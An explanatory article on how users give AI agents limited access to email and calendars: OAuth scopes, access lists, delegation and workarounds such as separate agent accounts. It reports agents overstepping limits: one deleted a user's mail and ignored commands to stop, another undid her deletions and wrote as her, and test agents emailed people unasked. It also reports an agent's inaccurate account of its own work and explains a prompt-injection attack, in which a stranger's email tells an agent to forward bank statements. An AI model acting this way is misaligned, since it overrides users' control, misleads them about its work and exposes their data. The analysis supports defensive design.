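# How people improvise limited access for AI agents, and what this shows about permission systems

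## How does an AI agent normally get access to someone's email and calendar?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions in software accounts for a person, as well as answer questions. With access to a mailbox and a calendar, an agent can find an invitation, check whether the person is free, reply, and add the meeting to the calendar. Users normally give an agent this access by connecting their account, which involves clicking a button, signing in and approving a list of permissions. Some people want the help but don't want to connect their account. They open a second account for the agent, forward it selected messages, share one calendar with it, or have it send them invitations as any other correspondent would. These workarounds use ordinary account features to set a limit that the permission screen does not offer, or does not offer clearly.

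To see what these people are avoiding, it helps to know what the button does.

### Connecting an account, step by step

The button starts an exchange under OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Before OAuth, users had to give the application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in plain text. It got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit what it reached or for how long. The only way to shut out one application was to change the password, which shut out all the others. OAuth instead gives each application its own credential, called a token. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

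With an agent and a Google account, the sequence in Google's developer guide runs roughly like this, once the developer has registered the agent's software with Google:

1. The software sends the user's browser to a Google page, and the request includes a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail, and it normally covers the whole account.
2. Google signs the user in and shows a consent screen with the permissions on it. Only Google sees the password.
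3. If the user approves, Google sends back a code, which the software exchanges for an access token and, where it has asked for lasting access, a refresh token. Google also returns the list of scopes the user really granted, which may be shorter than the list requested.
4. The agent calls the service, say to fetch this week's events, and attaches the access token. The service checks the token and answers.
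5. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one.

The user doesn't see step 5, which makes the connection last. A Google access token expires after an hour, according to the developer tutorial *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*, but the refresh token usually keeps working until the user revokes it. One exception is that Google gives most applications still marked as "Testing" a refresh token that expires in seven days, a limit that anyone who registers a home-made agent may well run into. Microsoft's consent page describes the lasting permission as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", which is accurate but easy to overlook. A grant is the access the user has given the application, including its scopes and duration. Revocation means ending a grant before it would expire.

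Google's consent screen usually gives the user some choice over what an application can access. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a productivity application that asks for both email and calendar. The user gets a checkbox for each and can allow the calendar but refuse Gmail. If an application asks for only one scope, the user can only accept or decline. Google (2025) extended the checkboxes to web apps built on its scripting platform and to Workspace add-ons. Other companies have offered less choice. Cloudflare's *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* says that users of the company's own consent screen could previously only approve or deny an application's full request.

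Even with checkboxes, users can only accept or reject each scope the developer requested, and can't grant part of one. A parent who wants an agent to read only mail from the school can't choose that unless the email service has defined such a scope and the developer has requested it.

### Scopes, access control lists and the account behind the token

Services also have an older kind of limit, the access control list. A scope restricts kinds of action across an account, whereas an access control list belongs to one resource, such as a calendar, and records which accounts may do what with it. According to *Acl*, Google's reference page for calendar access control lists, each entry has a grantee and a role, and roles range from seeing busy times to managing the calendar. (The grantee field is named "scope", but it is unrelated to OAuth scopes.) The grantee can be a user, a group, a whole domain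 or the public, but not an application, so an agent can have its own entry only if it has its own account.

Both limits apply to every call. "Granting a scope isn't enough", as Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* puts it: the call fails if the application lacks the scope, and it also fails if the signed-in user has no right to the resource. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the result as an intersection, which in symbols is

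effective authority = (actions the token's scopes allow) ∩ (actions the account's rights allow)

An agent's effective authority is what it can actually do. In Microsoft's example, a user called Tom lets an application read "all" files, but the application can read only the files Tom can already open, including those colleagues have shared with him directly or through a team. Companies can also install applications that run under their own identity with no user signed in. No user's access limits these applications, so the same permission lets them read every file in the organisation. Only an administrator can approve this, and it is not how a private person connects an agent.

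A hypothetical user, Maya, has an agent that asks for permission to read mail, send mail, and view and edit calendar events. She could connect her own account, or she could open a new account for the agent, forward it six messages from her daughter's school, and share the family calendar with it for viewing only. The consent screen would list the same three permissions for either account.

| What the agent tries to do | Token for Maya's account | Token for the new account |
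|---|---|---|
| Read a message from the school | Works | Works, if she forwarded it |
| Read last year's bank statements | Works | Finds nothing in the mailbox |
| Look at Friday on the family calendar | Works | Works |
| Add a dentist appointment there | Works | Refused: viewing only |
| Look at Maya's work calendar | Works | Refused: not on its list |

The scopes are the same in both columns. Only the account behind the token has changed, and with it most of the answers.

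The second set can also change after the user has consented. If Maya gives the new account editing rights on the family calendar next week, the dentist appointment goes through under the same grant, without a new consent screen. This is convenient when she does it on purpose, but less so when somebody else shares a calendar full of private appointments with an account whose token already covers calendars, because the agent can then read those too.

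### Acting for someone and acting as someone

The choice of account also determines whose name appears on the agent's actions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own identity, and a token made for the purpose can identify both of them. In impersonation, the agent acts as the user, and whoever receives the request sees only the user. Impersonation doesn't necessarily give the agent more power, since Jones and colleagues note that it can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use.

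An ordinary connected mailbox partly fits both definitions. Microsoft calls the arrangement "delegated access", and the email service can identify the application it issued the token to. But for Maya's correspondents this is impersonation, because when the agent replies from her mailbox, the message carries her name, and the recipient cannot tell who wrote it unless she or the agent adds a note.

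Services can also have trouble telling an agent from the person it acts for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a working draft for the group that maintains OAuth, point out that no standard OAuth field marks a request as coming from an automated agent. In their example, Charlie lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers, and the database service takes this for an attack or scraping and locks the account, so Charlie loses access too. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a figure showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from a human.

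### OpenClaw and MCP

Much of the evidence about workarounds comes from people who use OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It was originally called Clawdbot, then Moltbot (Willison, 2026), and posts from early 2026 use all three names. Users run it on a machine they control and talk to it through a messaging app. It can work with local files and, given credentials to the user's accounts, with email, calendars and web services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw has more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and had passed 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026.

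MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to call tools offered by other services. An MCP server might offer tools for searching mail or creating an event, which any agent that supports the protocol can call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP now supports a newer version of OAuth, so scopes and consent screens still apply. It may even lead to a longer list of permissions, since Cloudflare observes that an MCP server might request a broad set because an agent could, in theory, use all of them. MCP can also add onward delegation, in which an agent passes some of its authority to another agent or tool. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but lacks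 a way to chain several.

### What an agent changes

Broad scopes are not new. Meeting schedulers and mail programs have held them for years, and a scheduler with permission to edit every event on a calendar has, on paper, permission to wreck the calendar. It normally doesn't, because a developer wrote code that does a few fixed things, and wrecking the calendar is not one of them. Microsoft's guidance is open about this reasoning. An administrator who lets an application update every user's profile is making a judgement about the application, namely that it will do the right things with that power. The scope could be loose because the code was tight. (Dishonest or hacked applications were always a problem, but at least the honest ones were predictable.)

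An agent's language model picks each action while the task is running. OpenClaw users extend their agent with "skills", which look like programs but are mostly written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues stress that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a service that checks an agent's identity learns little about what the agent will do next. A user who approves "edit calendar events" for an agent therefore comes closer to approving any edit that the words literally allow.

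Timing is another difficulty. Google advises developers to request a scope only when it is needed, for instance when the user presses "Add to Calendar", so that the reason for the request is obvious. This works if the user is present. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her agent on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, after some research, the agent needs permission to book a spot in a park, and a bare request for "parks.book" appears on her screen. Alice may have forgotten the picnic. She cannot ask which park it is or what it costs, and for all she knows, the request is a phishing attempt. Asking for every permission on Monday would avoid the interruption, but it might give the agent more access than the task turns out to need.

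Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that an agent will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attack is possible because, in the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the software adds the result of each tool call to the list of messages that holds the user's request, and the model chooses its next step based on the whole list. All four OpenClaw-type agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way, including one designed around security and another that runs inside a protective wrapper.

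Email is an especially awkward case because anyone who knows the address can send text that the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues describe an inbox as both a thing to protect and a source of hostile instructions, and they classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization. Suppose a stranger writes to Maya's own address and tells her assistant to forward him the latest bank statements. If the assistant complies, no OAuth check fails, because the token is valid, Maya granted the scopes for reading and sending, and the account is allowed to access its own mail. The service can't detect that a stranger prompted the forwarding.

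The service still enforces the intersection. If the stranger's message had reached the new account instead, the agent might have been fooled just as badly, but it could not have disclosed any bank statements, only six messages from a school.

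## What do users set up instead, and how strong is the evidence?

Maya is fictional, but several people have described set-ups close to hers. Most of their accounts date from the first months of 2026, when OpenClaw was new and its users were still working out what to let it access. The most detailed is *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)* (Vo, 2026). Claire Vo is a former software executive who founded ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers, and hosts a podcast about using AI. In January 2026 she spent a day testing the agent as a personal assistant and used most of the workarounds that other people describe one at a time.

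### Claire Vo's trial

Vo first created a new user account for the agent, which she named Polly, on an old MacBook Air that nobody was using. She hoped the separate account would add "a thin layer of protection" for the files on the machine. She talked to Polly through the messaging app Telegram and paired the two so that only she could give it orders. Anyone else who could message the agent might have reached her files or sent email on her behalf. She chose Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 over the more powerful Opus, partly because it cost less and partly because she was nervous about what Opus might do on its own.

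She refused to connect her personal accounts. She opened a new Google Workspace account for Polly, with its own email address, and created a vault in the password manager 1Password that only Polly could open. The vault held the agent's passwords and the key it needed to use Anthropic's model, but none of her own credentials.

Next she asked Polly how to give it access to a calendar. Polly took her through registering the software with Google, which the developer of a finished product would have done for her, and then gave her a link to a consent screen. The screen listed permission to see, edit, create and delete files, contacts, spreadsheets, calendar events and email. Vo only wanted the agent to look at her calendar, so she asked, "Do you really need all these scopes?" Polly said it did not, and made a new link to request only read access to the calendar.

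So the narrower scope had been available all along, and Polly had not asked for it. Vo could get a second, smaller request by complaining, because the agent was putting the request together for her alone. Somebody connecting a commercial product has nobody to complain to at that point and can at most clear whichever boxes Google shows. (Vo does not state whether she signed in to the screen with her own account or with Polly's. On Polly's new, empty account, even the long list would have exposed very little.)

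Polly's first real task was to put a visit to a company's studio on Vo's calendar. Polly couldn't find the event online, so Vo forwarded the confirmation email to its inbox. It picked out the details, suggested adding travel time, and asked for permission to write to her personal calendar. Vo said no and asked it to create the event on its own calendar and invite her, as a colleague would. This worked, and Polly later removed a duplicate event.

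Encouraged, she gave Polly write access to the family calendar and asked it to enter her children's basketball schedule, add recurring piano practices and look for conflicts. Polly confirmed each step on Telegram, but when she opened the calendar, every event was off by one day. Polly's tool also could not create recurring events, so it had added dozens of single ones, which she had to delete one at a time. As she did, Polly tried to restore them, apparently mistaking the deletions for a fault. It eventually said that it had been working out the days of the week "mentally", although Google's calendar service was supplying them.

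No permission check failed during any of this. Vo had allowed the agent to edit, and it edited badly. The calendar she had not given it access to was unharmed.

Polly's separate identity also sometimes limited what it could do. Polly built a small web app for Vo but could not publish it, because it had no account with the code host or the deployment service, and opening them seemed like too much hassle. Vo's favorite task needed none of her accounts. She asked Polly to read Reddit, find out what people wanted from products like hers, and email her a report, which she found excellent.

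She then uninstalled the agent, deleted its keys and removed the Telegram bot. She wrote that it felt too risky and that she had been fighting its tendency "to act as me rather than for me". This included writing emails as if it were her, even though it had its own address.

She soon started using OpenClaw again. Every's *OpenClaw* (2026), an article by Katie Parrott from 2 March, includes her among four people who had been running such agents daily for weeks. By the end of March, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *From skeptic to true believer*, she had nine of them on several Mac minis and old laptops. The same item reports that OpenClaw "deleted her family calendar" on her first attempt, but in January she described deleting things herself. Lenny's Newsletter also titled the January podcast episode *I gave Clawdbot (aka Moltbot) access to my computer, calendar, and emails*, although she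 had refused to hand over her own email. If accounts of a well-documented trial can differ this much within two months, anecdotes available only second-hand deserve some caution.

### What other people set up

Parrott reports that Vo thought of Polly as a new employee, and other users make the same comparison. Meller (2026), in *It's incredible. It's terrifying. It's OpenClaw*, describes a 1Password customer who installed the agent on a main laptop, "got spooked by how much it could touch", and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer then treated it like a new recruit, giving it its own mailbox and 1Password account. Vo, by contrast, started with little access and added to it. The customer is anonymous, and the story supports Meller's argument, made on 1Password's own blog, that agents should get their access through 1Password.

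*Clankers with claws* (Hansson, 2026) describes an agent that opened its own account. David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owner of the software company 37signals, ran the agent, OpenClaw, on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, to keep it away from his personal data and logins. He told it to sign up for a project tool. The form required an email address, so he sent the agent to HEY, his company's email service, where it registered on the first attempt. He later invited it to Basecamp, another of the company's products, as he would any other user. He gave the agent no access through programming interfaces, so he had no list of scopes to approve. Safety was only part of his purpose; he mainly wanted to see how little help an agent would need on websites built for people.

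An agent with its own accounts can still become powerful. Nat Eliason, an entrepreneur who spoke at the same event as Vo, also recommends separate accounts. According to Parrott, Eliason's agent Felix has its own X profile, a Stripe account for taking payments, a bank account and a crypto wallet, and it manages what he calls "a concerning amount of money". Keeping Felix out of Eliason's accounts does not limit how much it can lose from its own. *Give Your Agent Its Own Email Address*, an undated Nous Research guide for users of an agent called Hermes, tells them to create a new mailbox and "never hand it your personal inbox", and warns them not to use the new address for banking, password resets or account recovery. Those uses would gradually turn a low-value mailbox into a valuable one.

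Users can forward email to an agent by hand, as Vo did with a single message, or automatically. In *Nvidia NemoClaw*, a March 2026 thread on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter describes people who create a new Google account for the agent, set a rule that forwards their email to it, and share their calendar with it through Google's family sharing. The agent can send mail only from the new account, and it can create appointments and invite the user but can't change the user's existing ones. This gives the agent much more access than Vo's method. Unless the user narrows the forwarding rule, the agent gets a copy of every new message, and the only email limits left are that it can't read old mail or send from the user's own address.

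The commenter introduces the description with "People claim" and doubts that the result is worth the effort, since an agent made safe this way might be "only barely useful". Another commenter replies that user accounts have solved this problem for years, and that an assistant should simply get one. A third hasn't connected email or a calendar and is happy to have the agent push code to a separate GitHub account.

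People can also forward mail for reasons that have little to do with caution. Nylas' *How to ingest Gmail with email forwarding* explains how developers can send copies of a user's new Gmail messages to a mailbox that Nylas hosts for an agent. It lists skipping the verification Google requires for restricted scopes as one advantage.

Separate computers may be the most visible workaround, but they do the least to protect email. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, observed in January that people were buying Mac minis just for OpenClaw to keep it from destroying their main computer, but then connecting it to their private email anyway. A token for a mailbox works equally well from any machine. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* mentions creators who bought Mac minis to run the agent around the clock, not for protection,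 and reports that Best Buy had sold out of them in San Francisco by the end of one weekend. Advice about using a separate computer also conflicts. The takeaways in Every's article tell beginners to start on the laptop they already use, while the later guide in Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenClaw* tells them never to install the agent on a computer in active use.

Users can choose which accounts an agent can enter by choosing which passwords to share. Brandon Gell, Every's chief operating officer, switched from LastPass to 1Password because it offers service accounts, which are logins that can open only certain folders of passwords. Parrott explains that Gell's agent, Zosia, sees only what he puts in its folder. But the Amazon password gives Zosia access to the whole Amazon account. Gell has told it to leave most purchases in the cart until the end of the week, to keep him from buying on impulse.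 Amazon doesn't enforce this rule, so it works only as long as the model follows it.

A prepaid card would be stricter, because its limit applies whatever the model decides. The evidence for this setup is a single sentence in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, about a friend of the reporter who planned to give an agent a preloaded card with a $100 limit. The friend had not yet tried it.

| Arrangement | What it limits | What it leaves open | Described by |
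|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-owned email or workspace account | Which mail and files the agent can open; which address it sends from | Whatever the account later receives or acquires | Vo, Hansson, Meller (second-hand) |
| Forwarded messages | Which messages the agent reads | What it does with the copies; a broad rule forwards nearly everything | Vo (by hand), *Nvidia NemoClaw* (by rule, second-hand) |
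| Shared calendar | Which calendar the agent sees, and whether it can edit | Every event on that calendar, if it can edit | Vo |
| Invitation from the agent's calendar | Changes to events on the user's own calendar | Mistaken or unwanted invitations | Vo |
| Separate computer, system user or virtual machine | Local files and saved logins | Any online account the user connects | Vo, Hansson, Willison |
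| Limited password vault | Which accounts the agent can log in to | Everything inside those accounts | Vo, Parrott on Gell |
| Prepaid card | The total the agent can spend | What it buys | Scientific American (a plan) |

### People who connect their real accounts

Many other published accounts describe users giving agents broad access. Platformer's reviewer had connected an email account, a calendar and several note-taking and task apps within about ten minutes of installing the agent. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) described in October how an agent called Instinct managed email and tracked flights. Bhatia was as excited about it as about any AI product and also "slightly uncomfortable", mostly about privacy, but had kept using it for a month. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) cheerfully announced in late November that agents had taken over the inbox, and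 offered this as a future excuse for missed messages.

Some people start with a limit and then drop it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* relays a February story from the news site TechCrunch about Summer Yue, who works on AI security at Meta. Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. She then gave it access to her real inbox, where it deleted messages and kept going when she sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. The toy inbox was a good workaround while she used it, but the agent's success there persuaded her to trust it with more, much as one correct calendar event had persuaded Vo.

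Reviewers are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour, since they can hardly review an email agent without giving it access to their email. But Bhatia and Yue show that people who worry about access, or who study it professionally, may grant it anyway.

### The study of 73,093 Reddit posts

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) present by far the largest body of evidence on OpenClaw users. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments, written between 31 January and 26 April 2026, that mention the agent by any of its three names. A language model screened these for first-hand experience and kept 187,479. In a second pass, GPT-5 mini labelled each post with the main value at stake for its writer (such as privacy or affordability), the part of the agent it concerned, whether the writer described the value as met, and any consequence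 the writer reported. After both steps, 73,093 posts remained for the main analysis.

People checked the screening model's labels on 50 posts. Nine in ten of the posts it kept were first-hand, and it found 78% of the posts the checkers had identified as first-hand. For the second pass, six coders working in pairs reviewed 400 posts. The model's labels matched theirs in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of label, but scores were lower and more variable on a measure that gives rare categories equal weight. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the coders could see its labels while making their own decisions and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the coding rules. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not offer the figures as an error rate for the whole collection.

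The researchers use "Bounded Reach" for a group of values about what the agent may access and who controls that access, including security, privacy and control over one's own data. Writers described these values as met in 44.4% of the relevant posts, compared with 54.6% across all posts and 77.3% for values about the agent working autonomously, the highest figure. Some parts of an agent disappoint people whatever they value, so the researchers also calculated the rate they would expect for each group given the parts its posts discussed. Bounded Reach was 10.8 percentage points below its expected rate, the largest shortfall of any group.

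Under the coding rules, a value counts as unmet if the writer describes it as threatened, even when nothing has happened. The 44.4% figure is therefore not the share of users whose limits held, and it does not show that agents harmed the rest. Where Bounded Reach posts mentioned an outcome, the most common was exposure to risk (719 of 2,425 posts). Ma and colleagues found that these writers were typically describing access they had granted, rather than damage. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. The low figure mostly reflects unease, which is still informative because unease is a plausible motive for a workaround.

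A few of the quoted posts describe workarounds, or something close to them. One user ran OpenClaw on LightSail, a rented server, "to avoid it having access to my files". Another decided to use only models running on local hardware for internal material. The researchers conclude that useful work in this group happened within limits that users had set before the agent started.

Other users kept widening access. One was working on giving the agent a phone number and "access to a debit card with access to capital", roughly the opposite of giving it a $100 prepaid card. The researchers did not count cases for this finding. They read 20 randomly chosen excerpts for each of the two most common outcomes in each group of values, so they read 40 for the autonomy group, where the widening appeared. These excerpts are enough to establish that some users widen access, but not how many do or whether they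 outnumber the cautious users.

The study also can't show how common workarounds are. Ma and colleagues counted posts, not people, and couldn't link posts by the same writer, so one user may account for dozens. They also had no label for workarounds. A post about opening a second Gmail account for an agent would probably have been labeled as privacy or security, along with complaints about software flaws and questions about server settings. The researchers point out that Reddit users who tried OpenClaw in its first months were early adopters. People are also more likely to post about experiences that seem worth telling.

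### How common are these arrangements?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of people with an email or calendar agent keep it out of their main account, and none of the evidence above comes close to providing that figure.

The first-hand accounts are good evidence that the arrangements are possible and show how they behave. Vo's is especially useful because she reports her failures step by step. But Vo and Hansson both have long experience in software and a large audience, and even so, Vo needed two hours to install the agent. Parrott's article covers more set-ups in less detail, because it relays what four users told a session for more than 500 of Every's subscribers. Every also sells courses on such subjects. The Hacker News commenter is repeating what other people are said to do. Guides like the one from Nous Research show what a project recommends, but plenty of users ignore recommendations.

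Evidence from vendors is harder to judge. 1Password sells vaults and Nylas hosts mailboxes for agents, so both gain if giving an agent its own identity becomes normal. New sellers keep arriving, and Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, reports the early November launch of MachineMail, which gives agents inboxes and scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. The launch suggests that somebody expects demand. But agents can also use these inboxes to sign up for services and receive codes, which a company might want for an agent unconnected to anyone's personal mail. The number of agent mailboxes sold would therefore be weak evidence of how many people are protecting their own mailboxes.

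Academic studies of permissions have mostly asked about preferences. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gave each participant 20 permission decisions, and in five of them the imagined agent asked for data it did not need. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that there were 203 participants, all in the United States, and that the scenario was a personal assistant in the year 2049. Answers varied widely between people, and the same person would share a kind of data, such as location, with one app but not another. Account-wide scopes fit such preferences badly, so the study gives a reason to expect workarounds, but it can't show whether any of the participants would build one.

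*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes closer to real use because its student participants worked with OpenClaw itself, each completing five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. To avoid exposing anyone's personal data, the researchers filled the folders with invented documents and gave the agent a test email account. That setup is a workaround too, and it meant participants never had to decide whether to connect their own mailboxes.

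Email providers have far more data than any of these researchers, but even they might struggle to count how many users set up limited access for agents. Forwarding rules, second accounts and shared calendars are all ordinary features, and a calendar's access control list looks the same whether the other account belongs to an agent or a person.

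## Why do users give an agent its own account?

Most of the other workarounds depend on the agent having its own account. A forwarding rule needs an address to forward to, and Maya can't give an agent its own entry on the family calendar until it has an account.

When she opens that account, it has no access to anything of hers. An agent connected to it may have permission to read, send and delete mail, but the inbox is still empty. She then shares things one at a time, such as a message from the school or the calendar with the swimming lessons on it. She can picture each thing she is sharing, and she doesn't need to know what a scope is. When the agent writes to the school, its own address appears in the "From" line. When it changes an event, the calendar service attributes the change to the agent's account, so she can later tell its edits from her own.

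### Why a broad token does less harm here

An agent's effective authority depends on its token's scopes and its account's rights. A separate account reduces the rights without changing the scopes, which helps most when the scopes are far too broad or don't exist. For example, Nous Research has users connect the Hermes agent to its new mailbox with an app password, a password that the provider generates for one program. App passwords have no scopes. A program with one can read, send and delete mail, so only the mailbox's contents limit what the agent can read. Nous Research calls this "a small blast radius", which is fair for a mailbox with six school messages in it. An app password for Maya's own account would let the agent read all the mail she has kept.

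A separate account restricts what an agent can send much less than what it can read. The agent can read only the mail in that account, but if its token allows sending, it can write to any address. The separate account changes only the sender's name on those messages.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters. It tests several assistants in a simulated world of businesses and people who write back. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They gave OpenClaw the same access as Fo: its own mailbox, a Google account and a browser. Some tasks contained a trap, such as a user saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved. The assistant was supposed to ask before sending it.

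OpenClaw broke a rule in 46 of 174 trap runs, compared with 10 of 172 for Fo. The traps also covered private details and unsupported claims, so not all of these violations were unwanted emails. On the traps about contacting people, three ordinary models with basic instructions and the same tools behaved correctly in 45%, 65% and 68% of runs. Fo did so in 93%, partly because a check held messages until the user had answered. Its transcripts show that with the check on, the model still decided to send much the same unrequested emails as without it.

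Wajo has a stake in Fo's score. The researchers also didn't run the same agents without their own mailboxes, so we can't tell how much a separate mailbox helps. The study does show that an agent with its own mailbox can still write to people its user never meant to contact.

A separate account also raises the question of who can give it orders. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of Claude that works in shared Slack channels under its own accounts. A channel member who has no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if an administrator has given Claude access in that channel. Anthropic calls this "unusual" and plans an optional check on the requester's own permissions, which would add a third set to the overlap:

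effective authority = (token's scopes) ∩ (agent account's rights) ∩ (requester's rights)

Maya's account has no such check. If she shares the family calendar with the agent and lets her brother message it, he can probably find out what is on the calendar, even if she never shared it with him.

### Acting for someone without passing for them

Users may also want other people to know when the agent is writing. OpenClaw's *Delegate architecture*, the project's guide to using the agent in an organisation, describes two modes. In personal mode, the agent uses a person's credentials and replies as that person. In delegate mode, it has its own address, name and calendar, as an executive assistant would. The guide gives accountability as one reason for delegate mode, because messages clearly come from the agent.

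The other reason is to control what the agent can access. The organisation's account system enforces the limits even if OpenClaw's own settings fail, so the agent can't open a mailbox that nobody has shared with its account. The guide also recommends rules such as never sending external email without approval, but some of these are only text that the model reads at the start of each session, and the agent can ignore them.

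Anthropic's reasons have more to do with teams. Agents now carry out scheduled tasks long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people may direct the same agent in one channel, so it isn't obvious whose identity the agent should borrow. In direct messages, which involve only one person, Claude Tag still uses that person's accounts and name, and Anthropic recommends direct messages for drafting email. The company therefore treats a separate identity as a solution for shared work, whereas Vo wanted one for an assistant that worked only for her.

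Email has long had a way to name both the author of a message and whoever sends it for them. The 1982 mail standard, as quoted by Bernstein, who writes mail software, defined a "Sender" field for the "AGENT (person, system or process)" that sends a message, so the "From" field could name somebody else. A later version, quoted in Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender'*, gives the example of a secretary, whose address goes under "Sender" while the author's goes under "From". Calendar invitations have a similar SENT-BY label for someone acting on behalf of the organiser. Whether a recipient sees these labels depends on the service, and the main services built these features for human assistants.

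### What Gmail and Outlook offer human assistants

Gmail and Outlook both let a mailbox owner appoint a delegate, who signs in with a separate account and works on the owner's mail. This seems close to what Maya wants, but she wants to share only part of her mailbox.

Gmail doesn't let an account owner limit a delegate to reading email, or to seeing only mail from a particular sender, such as a school. According to Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email*, a delegate can read, send and delete the owner's email but can't change the password or chat with anyone. Missive's *Gmail Delegation* lists the lack of permission levels as a drawback. Missive sells an alternative, but Google's page supports the claim, since it describes only one kind of delegate.

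Outlook is much more flexible, because the owner sets a delegate's level of access for each folder. Microsoft's *About delegates* lists three levels. A Reviewer can read items, an Author can also create items and change those they created, and an Editor can change and delete the owner's items too. Drexel LeBow, a business school, tells its staff that by default a new delegate can read only meeting requests and responses in the inbox. If the owner sets the calendar, tasks, inbox, contacts and notes all to "None", the delegate can send messages for the owner but do nothing else, as Microsoft's *Allow messages to be sent on your behalf when sharing a folder* explains.

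Even in Outlook, an owner who lets a delegate see items marked private can't limit this to chosen folders, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Adding, Changing and Removing Delegate Access in Outlook 365*. A more serious problem for Maya is that Outlook offers delegate access only on work and school accounts.

| | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Who can appoint a delegate | Personal, work and school accounts | Work and school accounts |
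| What the delegate can read | The whole mailbox | Folders the owner chooses |
| Levels of access | One: read, send and delete | Reviewer, Author, Editor, or sending only |
| What recipients see | The delegate's address, unless a work administrator hides it | Both names, or only the owner's under "Send As" |
| Whether software can use it with the delegate's token | Apparently not | Yes |

The "Send As" entry refers to a separate permission. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* distinguishes "Send on Behalf", where the recipient can see that one person sent the message for another, from "Send As", where nothing indicates this. Owners can grant Send on Behalf themselves, but only an administrator can grant Send As. In the terms used here, Send on Behalf is delegation and Send As is impersonation. Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account* describes a similar choice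 for administrators, who can show both the owner's and the delegate's addresses on a delegate's messages, or only the owner's.

An agent normally reaches a mailbox through a programming interface, but Gmail delegation seems to work only on the web. In *Can Gmail API access a delegated user’s mailbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone reports that a delegate's token returned only the delegate's own messages. The one substantive reply says that Google treats web and API access separately. This is thin evidence, though the questioner had tried it. An agent could still open the delegated mailbox in a browser, but it would then have access to the whole mailbox.

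Microsoft does support delegation through its programming interface, and it enforces both halves of the effective-authority rule. In one of its examples, Adele Vance is signed in to an application that has the scope for sending shared mail. She can send mail for Allan Deyoung, who has given her Send on Behalf permission, but the service returns an error when the application tries to send for Patti Fernandez, who has given her no permission. Microsoft's *Get Outlook messages in a shared or delegated folder* describes the same rule for reading mail. Garth shares his inbox with John, and an application that John signs in to can then read it. Without Garth's permission, the same request fails, however broad the application's scope.

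An organisation can therefore build something close to Maya's ideal in Outlook, although OpenClaw's instructions are less strict. In its Microsoft 365 setup, an administrator creates an account for the agent, gives it Send on Behalf permission, and registers an application that can read the mailboxes of both the agent and the person it works for. Access is limited only by mailbox, so the agent can read all of that person's mail.

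For Google Workspace, OpenClaw relies on domain-wide delegation, which Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes as a way to let applications access users' data without asking for their consent. To avoid impersonating anyone, OpenClaw is supposed to use it only to sign in as the agent's account, never as the person. But domain-wide delegation isn't confined to one account, so an administrator who follows the instructions also gives the software the power to impersonate other people.

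### Naming both parties in a token

OAuth's closest equivalent to Send on Behalf is token exchange, the extension by Jones and colleagues that the first section introduced. The agent's software sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, a subject token that represents Maya and an actor token that represents the agent. If the server accepts the request, it can issue a new token that identifies both. For a calendar, the contents might look like this:

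```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "act": { "sub": "mayas-agent@example.com" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) claim identifies Maya, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. The other lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. If the software sends no actor token, the result is impersonation. Maya's own token can also carry a "may_act" claim, which authorizes this particular agent in advance to act for her.

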